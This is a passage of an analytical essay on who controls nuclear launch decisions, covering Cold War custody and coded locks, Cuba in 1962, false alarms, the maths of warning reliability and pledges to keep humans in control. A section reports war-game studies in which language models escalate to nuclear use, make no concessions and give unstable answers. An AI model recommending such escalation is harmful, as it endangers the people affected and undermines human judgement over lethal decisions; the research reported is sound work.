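In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of atomic bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, so the Air Force would have had to get bombs from the commission before using them. In 1948 Harry Truman refused a military request for custody. His defence secretary, James Forrestal, wrote in his diary that Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use a bomb.

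Wainstein and colleagues write that the government defended civilian custody rigidly in the early years, then relaxed it with surprising speed as the Soviet threat and the military's operational needs grew. The early bombs had removable nuclear cores, which allowed a compromise: civilians kept the core and the military held the rest of the weapon. In 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred a few cores to the Air Force. Later designs sealed the core inside the weapon, which made the compromise impractical, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

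American presidents thus gave up physical control in peacetime, when they should have kept it if the power explanation were right. They seem either not to have seen their generals as rivals or to have worried more about being too slow. This is consistent with Feaver's framework, because a country with no history of military coups has less reason to accept delay.

Soviet leaders were less trusting. Western accounts generally say that the security service guarded the early Soviet warheads, away from the forces that would have fired them. By 1962 a specialised part of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, handled them. Beloborodov, who took the warheads to Cuba that year, writes in *The War was Averted* that his unit received its orders directly from the head of the directorate and that the work was "highly centralized", with special oversight from the country's leaders. Before his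 ship sailed, specialists secretly fitted it with explosive charges, to which Beloborodov carried the key, so that he and the captain could sink it if an enemy tried to capture it.

Separate custody protected Khrushchev against an ambitious missile commander, but much less against his defence minister, who was in charge of both the missiles and the warheads. A leader who mainly feared a military coup might have left the warheads with the security service. That would have had its own risks, since the head of the KGB joined the plot that removed Khrushchev in 1964.

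Moscow trusted its allies least of all. In the early 1960s it supplied East European armies with aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but kept the warheads under Soviet guard, according to *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995). East Germany alone had some 16 storage sites. A senior East European officer later said that neither his side nor Soviet officials without direct responsibility for the sites could enter them. If Moscow had issued warheads to the allied armies, it would also have taken direct command of their missiles and aircraft.

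At a Warsaw Pact meeting in January 1965, Romania pressed hardest for a share in decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union refused, probably without knowing how strong its grounds were. Raymond Garthoff recounts in the same bulletin that in October 1963 the Romanian foreign minister had secretly told the American secretary of state that Romania would stay neutral in any war arising from an adventure like the one in Cuba.

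But Kramer gives another reason for refusing to share control that has little to do with guarding power. If Soviet leaders had decided to use nuclear weapons in Europe, they would have wanted their forces to fire before the battlefield changed. An East German official with a veto might have hesitated over a target in West Germany. Sole control was therefore faster as well as safer for Moscow, so the desire for speed favoured concentrating authority in this case.

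China keeps nearly all its warheads in central storage, which fits the first half of the prediction very well. But the second half fits badly, because China's rules apparently require an order from its leaders for any retaliation, with no exception if they have been killed. This would hold even if the leaders expected to die in a first strike.

### A lock inside the weapon

Storing warheads apart from missiles takes power away from officers but makes the weapons slow to use. Because of its allies, the United States found a way to keep weapons ready while relying less on the people who held them. Around 1960, NATO allies' aircraft stood ready on European runways with American nuclear bombs aboard. At some bases, little more than an American sentry prevented the pilots from taking off with them.

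On 6 June 1962 Kennedy decided to buy "permissive links" for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) applied the decision to weapons held by both American and allied forces. In an attached paper, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, considered the danger from an "individual psychotic" and from troops who might use a weapon too early in a tense period or in battle.

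A permissive action link contains a switch that keeps the warhead's arming circuits broken until someone enters the correct code. The crew has the weapon, while a higher headquarters holds the code and releases it when leaders authorise use. Later versions have longer codes and disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. A thief with five guesses at a six-digit code, for example, would have a one in 200,000 chance of success. Designers also bury the switch deep in the weapon, so anyone trying to bypass it would probably ruin the warhead.

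Many American officers resisted the coded locks. They feared that a switch would fail or a code would not arrive, and some disliked the suggestion that their own troops needed locking out. Bruce Blair later claimed that Strategic Air Command had undermined the locks on Minuteman missiles by setting every code to eight zeros, which the crews knew, and leaving them that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy avoided such devices on its missile submarines for another twenty years. It had a much stronger argument, which was that submarine crews could be out of contact.

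According to Kramer, the Soviet Union followed with electronic locks on its strategic missiles in the second half of the 1960s and on shorter-range weapons by the early to mid-1970s. The selection argument does not predict this kind of imitation. Both countries adopted a technology that made weapons somewhat harder to fire because it let leaders disperse them without dispersing the ability to use them.

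The locks support the view that leaders were protecting their own power only if that view includes threats other than coups. Kennedy worried about allies, unstable individuals and officers who might act too soon, but nobody in Washington seems to have expected an officer to use a stolen bomb to seize the presidency.

### Local authority in Cuba, 1962

In the autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons in Cuba, where an American invasion could have cut off their commander from Moscow. *Last Nuclear Weapons Left Cuba in December 1962* (National Security Archive, 2013) counts 98 tactical warheads, meant mainly for fighting an invasion force. Eighty were for cruise missiles, twelve were for Luna short-range rockets and six were bombs. The editors believe that Soviet officers needed codes from Moscow to fire the longer-range missiles, but could physically have used the tactical weapons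 without them.

Kramer thinks none of the weapons in Cuba had technical locks, and his argument relies more on procedure. Troops stored the warheads apart from the missiles, and Beloborodov testified that his custodians would have needed their own special codes before releasing any warheads. The missile officers needed separate orders from the General Staff. A commander who wanted to act alone would have had to persuade both the custodians and the missile officers to disobey.

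That commander was General Issa Pliev. Khrushchev and Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, had chosen him partly because he was an old friend of both. On 8 September the defence ministry drafted an order that would have let Pliev use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow and had no other means of defence, but Malinovsky never signed it. Kramer concludes that Pliev had no authority to use nuclear weapons at any point in the crisis.

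Others disagree. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said that Malinovsky had given commanders the same permission orally before they left. Several veterans said they had received it. The National Security Archive does not resolve the disagreement, but considers it very likely that Soviet troops would have used the weapons against an American landing, regardless of their orders.

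The documents from October show Moscow tightening its control as war came closer. While Soviet leaders waited for Kennedy to announce that he had discovered the missiles, they briefly considered using tactical nuclear weapons against an airborne assault, according to the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962). Malinovsky suggested waiting for details of Kennedy's speech. On 26 October Pliev asked for permission to move warheads closer to the missiles and to prepare the tactical missiles for launch. Moscow refused both requests.

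The next day Malinovsky (1962) wrote to Pliev in *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV*, which used code names for both men. The telegram said, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons". The ban covered missiles, cruise missiles, Luna rockets and aircraft, and applied unless Moscow ordered otherwise. The National Security Archive takes this as indirect support for Gribkov, since a minister has more reason to forbid the use of nuclear weapons if his officers may think they are allowed to use them. But the word "confirm" suggests that a ban was already in force, and Kramer cites two earlier telegrams that had imposed one.

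The prediction of tight peacetime control fails if Gribkov was right about the oral permission, because Soviet leaders would then have given some authority away while they were safe. It holds if Kramer is right. On either account, the prediction that leaders loosen control when they fear war is hard to reconcile with the crisis. By 27 October Soviet leaders had more reason to fear a nuclear war than at almost any other time, and they tightened control.

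A defender of this view could answer that Soviet leaders expected danger but not decapitation. They could still give orders, and the most likely way for a war to reach Moscow was for somebody in Cuba to fire first. I think this answer works, but it weakens the case for power as the motive. Even if Khrushchev did not see Pliev as a rival, he could have refused him because a frightened officer on a beach might start a war that destroyed the Soviet Union. A Soviet anti-aircraft crew had just shown him this risk on 27 October by shooting down an American reconnaissance plane, although its rules allowed it to fire only at aircraft carrying out an attack.

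Glaeser, a sociologist, argues that deploying units for a crisis soon caused both Kennedy and Khrushchev problems in controlling their forces, though each believed the other still had control of his.

Soviet leaders also came close to giving nuclear weapons to a foreign government. Before the crisis, Khrushchev seriously considered letting Fidel Castro command the Luna rockets and the bombers. In early November his envoy to Cuba, Anastas Mikoyan, proposed gradually handing over all the weapons still on the island, and Moscow approved this the next day. The Americans did not know the tactical warheads were there.

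Castro's behaviour changed Soviet leaders' minds about giving Cuba tactical nuclear weapons. In October he had urged a Soviet nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded, and in November he ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft. He also told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. On 22 November Mikoyan told him that an unpublished Soviet law, which Mikoyan had most likely invented, prohibited their transfer. Castro suggested hiding the warheads in caves, but they left Cuba on 1 December. Leaders who instinctively guarded every nuclear weapon as a source of power would probably not have needed Castro's behaviour to show them the risk of handing some over.

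### What launch authority is worth to a leader

Nuclear weapons are of little use in a struggle for power at home. A general who wants to replace the president needs tanks, a television station and the loyalty of troops in the capital, and long-range missiles provide none of these. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from his nuclear communications. His launch authority had not protected him, and the coup failed even though the plotters had gained control of the system. A rival with nuclear weapons could still blackmail a government or drag it into a war, so leaders had some reason to worry, but less than the comparison with private armies suggests.

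Another problem with the second half of the prediction is that a leader who cares only about power gains nothing from retaliation after death. Delegation could still help such a leader by deterring a decapitation strike, but only if the enemy knew or suspected that others could retaliate. Eisenhower kept his predelegation orders secret, and the Soviet Union never announced Perimeter. Leaders who secretly arranged for retaliation after their own deaths must have cared about something besides their own power, such as their country, their party or revenge.

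### Whether a machine is safer than a general

If distrust of subordinates kept launch authority at the top, it could also be a reason to automate. A dictator who fears both a decapitation strike and his own officers might prefer an automatic system to predelegating launch authority to them. It would avoid the risk that officers with political ambitions or factional loyalties stage a coup, or that they lose their nerve or decide the leader has gone mad.

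The history of Perimeter offers a little support for this view. According to the designer Viktor Surikov, a senior party official approved a fully automatic trigger, but the military rejected it. This is what we would expect if politicians saw automation as a way to bypass the generals. But the official was responsible for military industry, so he may simply have liked what his engineers had built.

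The usual reply is that people still have to build and maintain an automatic launch system. Engineers decide which sensor readings count as an attack, technicians replace parts, and guards control access to the switch. Any of them might be able to disable the system or make it launch. A leader who replaces officers with a machine therefore transfers some of the officers' power to people who are less visible and perhaps harder to supervise.

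Misusing a machine may also take fewer people. Suppose an unauthorized launch requires five officers to cooperate, and each has a one in ten chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, all five will agree only once in 100,000 cases. If a single engineer, equally willing, can alter the software alone, the chance is one in ten. Real conspirators influence one another, so the first figure is too low, but someone is still more likely to refuse when several people must agree. A leader could divide the engineers' work so that no one person could change the system, but would then depend on a group again.

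Leaders already depend to some extent on the technicians who build and maintain the coded locks. A corrupt technician could sabotage a lock to stop a weapon from working or to remove one barrier to its use, but a crew would still have to fire it. Sabotaging an automatic launch system would be more dangerous because it could start a war without a crew's involvement.

This reply is strongest against a machine that is always running. Soviet leaders had to activate Perimeter before it could do anything, and they could have kept the same switch for a version without officers. Such a machine would have given the engineers much less power in peacetime, and the leaders would not have had to trust anyone in the bunker during a war. A leader concerned only with power might have found that attractive. The wish to keep power therefore explains the reluctance to trust generals and allies better than it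 explains the decision not to automate. Danilevich gave a different reason for that decision, which was that the system might start a war by accident.

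## The view that warning systems were too unreliable to act alone

Danilevich rejected an automatic trigger because it might start a war by accident, a concern unrelated to guarding power. Warning systems on both sides reported attacks that were not happening, and each time officers had to work out that the reports were wrong. These errors gave a government reason enough not to let the equipment launch missiles by itself, even if it had no moral objections and trusted its generals.

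American officials said much the same after a run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) predicted in their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that there would be more and that the country would have to rely on "the collective judgment of the people manning the system". Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to be prepared for another false alert but expected "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

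### Five false alarms

The earliest well-known false alarm came at Thule in 1960, when the new radar registered echoes from the moon as missiles, but the computers predicted no impact points. A Soviet attack was also unlikely because Khrushchev was in New York at the time for the United Nations General Assembly. It is unclear how long officers took to dismiss the alarm.

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Simulated data had got into NORAD's live computer system. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, while the National Security Archive blames routine testing of an overloaded computer. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off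 without him. About six minutes later, satellite data did not confirm any missiles.

The procedure that Hart and Goldwater describe makes it doubtful that leaders considered retaliating during the November alarm, although the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that they "decided against retaliation". Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The president joined only at the third level, a missile attack conference. The November alarm reached the second level, and nobody had ever convened the third.

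A famous story about the November alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, wrote that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes the passage in connection with the November alarm. But Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the number is far from 1,400. The hour fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 better, and Odom is known to have listened that night to the Pentagon's conference call, which he described as "eerie".

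The June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m., when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to start their engines, because he was instructed to alert them on any indication of an attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's command centre then received a report of submarine-launched missiles. A command plane in the Pacific took off.

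Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were shown different attacks. A single faulty chip had caused the error. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip changed some zeros to twos at random, and NORAD had no display showing what it was sending. On 6 June engineers reproduced the fault by running the same equipment again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

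Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States was close to nuclear war in June 1980. That seems right, since starting a bomber's engines does not commit anyone to an attack. But they also asked, and could not answer, whether officers busy tracing bad data would have recognised a real attack that arrived just after it.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came in September 1983, when satellites reported five American intercontinental missiles that would land in perhaps 20 minutes. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from unusual clouds. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, so he did not escalate.

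Petrov had neither the authority nor the means to launch anything, although popular accounts sometimes suggest that he did. His job was to report what the satellites had detected. If he had reported the alarm as a genuine attack, the General Staff's command centre would still have had to accept the report and call the country's leaders together. According to Podvig, the leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating. Soviet radars could also have shown that no missiles were coming.

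Petrov could therefore have directly triggered at most an emergency call among frightened men. That would have been dangerous, since Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner that month, but several other people would also have had to make mistakes before a launch. Brookings assumes that Soviet doctrine probably required immediate retaliation against any incoming attack, but Podvig's evidence contradicts this.

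The last of the five happened after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The alarm activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear suitcase, and he said the next day that he had used it for the first time. Within several minutes, the Russians could see that the rocket was flying away from their territory. Some writers call this the closest the world has come to an accidental nuclear war, although opening the suitcase put Yeltsin in touch with his advisers without launching anything, and there was no crisis with Washington to make an attack plausible.

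The people involved relied on different checks. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would have failed in November 1979, when the screens showed an attack of the size planners feared. Comparing the display with the sensors ended both American alarms, but it could not have helped Petrov at first because his sensors were at fault. A machine could make any one of these comparisons, and after June 1980 NORAD added programs that checked each message against the original data. But engineers generally add such a check after learning which fault to look for, while the officers had to recognise faults that nobody had described to them.

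However, the five cases are not a fair sample of human judgement, because if a false alarm had led an officer to start a nuclear war, there might be no one left to study the record.

### How often an alarm is true

Even an accurate warning system will usually be wrong when it sounds if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that real attacks come at a rate of *a* per year, that the system detects a share *d* of them, and that it also gives *f* false alarms a year. The share of alarms that are true is

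*d* × *a* / (*d* × *a* + *f*).

If a real attack came once in 1,000 years and a warning system detected 99% of attacks, the system would give 0.00099 true alarms a year. If it also gave one false alarm a year, only about 0.1% of its alarms would be true. Improving detection to 100% would barely change that share, but cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 years would raise it to about 91%.

The next table repeats the calculation for more dangerous times. All the rates are assumptions. The last row corresponds to a two-week crisis with about a 4% chance of attack.

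| Rate of real attacks | One false alarm a year | One in 100 years | One in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| One in 10 years | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| One a year | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |

The first column roughly matches the American system around 1980, depending on what counts as an alarm. Hart and Goldwater report that in the 18 months to June 1980 there were 3,703 routine conferences and 147 missile display conferences, which dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference. Two came from the computer faults already described. The third came from a falling rocket body that registered on radar as a missile launch, and the fourth from real missiles that a Soviet submarine force had fired in training. A machine that launched whenever an alarm got this far would have launched a nuclear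 attack four times in those 18 months. The figures show how much sorting people did, though nobody would have set a machine's threshold so low.

The rule worked out for Perimeter also limits how often false alarms can occur. If *r* is the chance that waiting would make retaliation impossible, and a mistaken war is as bad as an unanswered attack, launching at once makes sense only when the false alarm rate *f* is smaller than *r* × *d* × *a*. False alarms would therefore have to be rarer than real attacks. With *r* at 90% and one real attack in 1,000 years, they would have to occur less than once in about 1,100 years.

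This argument against automatic launch is strongest in peacetime and much weaker in a crisis, when a government would be most tempted to turn such a system on. If the rate of real attacks rose to one a year, the same rule would allow almost one false alarm a year. But the false-alarm rate would probably rise too, as both sides moved their forces and interfered with each other's sensors. If that rate went from one a year to ten, the share of true alarms would fall from 50% back to 9%. Someone also has to estimate *a*, the chance that the enemy intends to attack, because satellites can't measure it.

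### Whether AI would change the numbers

AI could remove some of the old causes of false alarms. Software trained on years of satellite images might recognise sunlight on clouds, and a program that compared the displays in June 1980 could have noticed at once that they disagreed. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argued that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time, but that states would be more likely to take risks with it when they feared losing their ability to retaliate. If so, the first government to rely on a machine might be the one that most feared losing that ability, and its sensors might be poor.

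Combining more kinds of sensor should improve reliability the most, because unrelated faults rarely happen together. But it would not have prevented either of the American false alarms, which began in NORAD's computers and communication equipment rather than in the sensors. In June 1980, it helped that the satellites and the radar used to detect submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to the other command posts, where it showed no attack.

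A shortage of data limits AI more in judging whether a launch is an attack than in detecting the launch. Satellites have recorded a great many missile launches, and according to Hart and Goldwater the American system already compared each new heat source with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Engineers therefore have plenty of examples for training a program to recognize a launch, but none of a nuclear missile attack on a nuclear power. In March 1980, sensors correctly detected four missiles in a Soviet training launch, but one seemed to threaten an unusual area, and people had to decide what it meant. Engineers could train a program on simulated attacks, but it would then learn what its designers expected an attack to look like.

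Deception is harder to fix than random faults, because an enemy can study the system and choose the moment. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 years covers only accidents, not the risk that someone imitates a launch or breaks into the software that combines the data. O'Brien made this point against Lowther and McGiffin. Better AI could help the defender, but an attacker could also use it to produce more convincing fakes. People can be deceived too, but they can telephone the other government or wait.

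Brookings argues that an AI system trained on the doctrine of 1983 might have read the five missiles reported to Petrov as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. It concedes that a very good system could have shown restraint and that a different officer might not have. A programmer could also have written Petrov's rule into the software, so that it ignored small attacks, but an enemy who learned of the rule could then have opened with a small attack.

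### Language models in simulated crises

Petrov's reasoning about what an enemy would plausibly do resembles a large language model's output more than a radar's measurements. Several researchers have tested how such models behave in simulated crises.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first of these tests in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional countries, which interacted for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps. Of the four models with safety training, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took them at most 0.21% of the time. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose them about 7% of the time. The researchers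 presented the work as a proof of concept, and all five models are now long out of date.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a rule simulating accidents escalated to all-out war.

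The 95% figure, which AI Frontiers reported as how often models chose nuclear use, is the share of games in which they chose it at least once, not the share of decisions. Games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 9% chance of nuclear use, about 95% of games would include at least one. The decisions were not independent, so this only illustrates how a modest rate per decision can produce an alarming rate per game.

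Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game, so a model that held back against an aggressive rival lost ground. A more useful result is that GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change, and 21 games are too few to settle the question. Still, a model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline may not stay restrained under a time limit like the one a nuclear warning imposes.

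In a larger study published in August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

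The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times with the options in random order, and on escalation all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. The study used multiple-choice questions, which left out choices such as asking for more information. It also had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another just as often.

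The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told models that they were advising one side in a board game in which a nuclear launch would win at once, with no possibility of retaliation. In a version where its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when instructed to reason in English and 37% when instructed to reason in Japanese, though the rest of the prompt was always in English. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. The game was far from a real decision, since a real enemy can usually hit back and the prompt deliberately left out moral considerations, but few generals would accept an adviser whose view depended on the language it was told to reason in.

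None of these studies measured whether a model can tell a false alarm from a real attack. Payne came closest, because a side in his games could see that its opponent had escalated but not that the escalation was accidental. The simulations therefore give little reason to think that language models would have done worse than Petrov at his task. The models' instability is better evidence for keeping people in charge, because an officer who relied on one in a crisis could get a different recommendation by asking again.

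### How long restraint would last

If people kept the launch decision only because the equipment was unreliable, they should lose that decision once the equipment is good enough. Planners at Strategic Air Command reasoned similarly in 1968 about firing on warning, a related step. They expected political objections to it to weaken as sensors improved.

The events of 1979 partly support them. Launch on warning entered the American war plan on 1 October, two days before a radar on the west coast mistook the falling rocket body for a missile and less than six weeks before the simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens. The Carter administration kept the option. According to the Office of the Historian, the false alarms made it more concerned to improve its command and warning systems. Officials treated unreliability as a fault to repair. It was a reason to keep a person between the warning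 and the launch, but it did not stop them from planning to act on a warning.

More reliable warning systems would also leave officers with fewer mistakes to catch. Suppose a system gives one false alarm in 100 years and officers catch 99% of its false alarms. On average, one would get past them every 10,000 years. If engineers then made the system a hundred times more reliable, it would match that record without officers. Officers could still reduce the rate to one in a million years, but they would prevent far fewer mistakes and take just as many minutes to do it. As systems improved, a government that cared only about errors and speed would at some point decide that saving those minutes mattered more than preventing the remaining errors.

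How soon a warning system became reliable enough to act alone would depend on which defect had been holding it back. Engineers have already solved many problems like faulty chips and misread clouds. But there will be no real attacks to learn from as long as peace lasts, and an enemy who wants to deceive the system will get better at it as the system improves. Governments that keep human launch authority because of these last two problems could keep it through several generations of better sensors.

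A government might also trust its system long before it was ready, because thirty years without a false alarm would look like excellent evidence. That record would show with 95% confidence only that false alarms come less often than about once in ten years. Showing with the same confidence that the system met the standard of one false alarm in 1,100 years would take about 3,300 years without one.

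## The view that states held back on principle

On this view, leaders kept launch authority in human hands because they believed a person must answer for the use of nuclear weapons. They would refuse to let a machine launch even if its sensors became so good that a government worried only about errors might allow it.

### The nuclear taboo

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald made the best-known case that moral belief restrains nuclear states. She used "taboo" to mean a widely shared belief that nobody should use nuclear weapons first. She argued that deterrence alone could not explain why the United States never used nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none. In her account, the taboo grew out of public protest, pressure from non-nuclear states and the convictions of some leaders.

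Presidential launch authority began partly as a matter of principle. The original order of July 1945 let American forces drop further atomic bombs on Japan as soon as the bombs were ready. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman stopped this and required his own approval for the next bomb. Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, recorded in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible.

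Eisenhower, by contrast, wanted to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary more than any other president did. In March 1953 he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. He later gave his commanders advance authority to use them, and he delegated more freely than any other president, as we would expect if states held back on principle.

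Johnson fits this view less well. In a 1964 speech, he falsely claimed sole control of nuclear weapons and said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He apparently believed the second statement, yet that year he had renewed Eisenhower's orders delegating authority to use nuclear weapons, and he left the orders in force until 1968.

Some scholars doubt that the taboo is as strong as Tannenwald thought. American leaders also had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, such as a lack of suitable targets and fear of how Moscow and Beijing would respond. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was no more likely to succeed than a conventional one, and about half did when it was twice as likely.

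The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons first, but most proposals for automatic launch concern retaliation. The taboo may explain why leaders treat nuclear use as unlike any other decision. Even a strong taboo would not settle who or what should retaliate, however, so the case against a machine that only retaliates needs other grounds.

### Someone to answer for it

One possible source of the principle is the philosophy of autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that nobody is responsible when a weapon makes its own choices, because its programmers could not have foreseen them, its commander did not make them, and the machine cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is wrong, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

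Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the president who switched on their automatic system would be responsible for what followed. This is convincing if the attack is real, but responsibility for a launch on a false alarm would be much harder to assign, because no person would have judged that an attack was happening.

Another argument is that the officers in Perimeter's bunker could refuse to launch, whereas a machine built to retaliate could not. Shanahan thinks machines cannot replicate human abilities such as moral judgement and emotional awareness, and he calls the launch decision "a distinctly human responsibility".

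But moral concerns can also be a reason to automate. Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that it might be right to threaten retaliation to prevent a war, even though carrying out the threat would be wrong. An enemy may guess that decent leaders would not go through with it. A machine would make the threat believable without anyone having to do the killing later. Most people would probably answer that whoever builds the machine has done the same wrong earlier, but that objection applies to the deterrent threat as well as the automation.

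No historical case clearly shows whether states held back on principle or because they feared accidents, since no government has ever had a machine it fully trusted. The closest thing to a test is what governments have said since 2022, while AI was improving quickly.

### What governments have promised

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, recommended that the United States and other key states affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use. The statements that followed appear below in order, mostly as the Arms Control Association quotes them. The Russian wording is an unofficial translation.

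| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | British defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| August 2022 | Joint American, British and French paper | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions |
| October 2022 | American Nuclear Posture Review | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions |
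| September 2024 | Seoul "Blueprint for Action" | Almost the same as the joint paper |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions |
| 2025 | Pakistan, in a submission to the UN | Human control over nuclear use is "a principle Pakistan supports" |
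| November 2025 | Chinese white paper on arms control | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" |
| February 2026 | India's foreign secretary | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| May 2026 | American national report | "in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| May 2026 | Russian national report | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
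| 2026 | French national report | Refers back to the joint paper of 2022 |

The national reports were for the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three Western powers had submitted their joint paper to the previous conference. India repeated its position at the United Nations on 19 October 2026, when its delegate said the decision "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

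The American commitment began as a single sentence in the Nuclear Posture Review. Pranay Vaddi, who later ran arms control policy on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the sentence belongs to a paragraph on unintended escalation. Chris McGuire, who had proposed the idea at the White House, said it slipped in almost because Pentagon officials "had bigger fish to fry". Vaddi remembers the American commitment as the first, with Britain and France following later that year. Britain and France published theirs before the United States did, but the Pentagon had sent Congress a classified version of the review in March 2022, so Vaddi may still be right.

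China took longer to persuade. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), China did not adopt the non-binding blueprint from the Seoul summit on military AI, though about 60 of the 100 countries there did, including Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers. The organisers had not invited Russia. Earlier that summer, the White House had disclosed that China would not commit to keeping nuclear decisions with humans.

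Two months after Seoul, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed human control of nuclear weapons in a single sentence. *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024) reported it as the first such declaration by the two countries. Vaddi says the United States had worked towards it for a couple of years. He considers it a win that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". He thinks it shows that the two countries share an intent.

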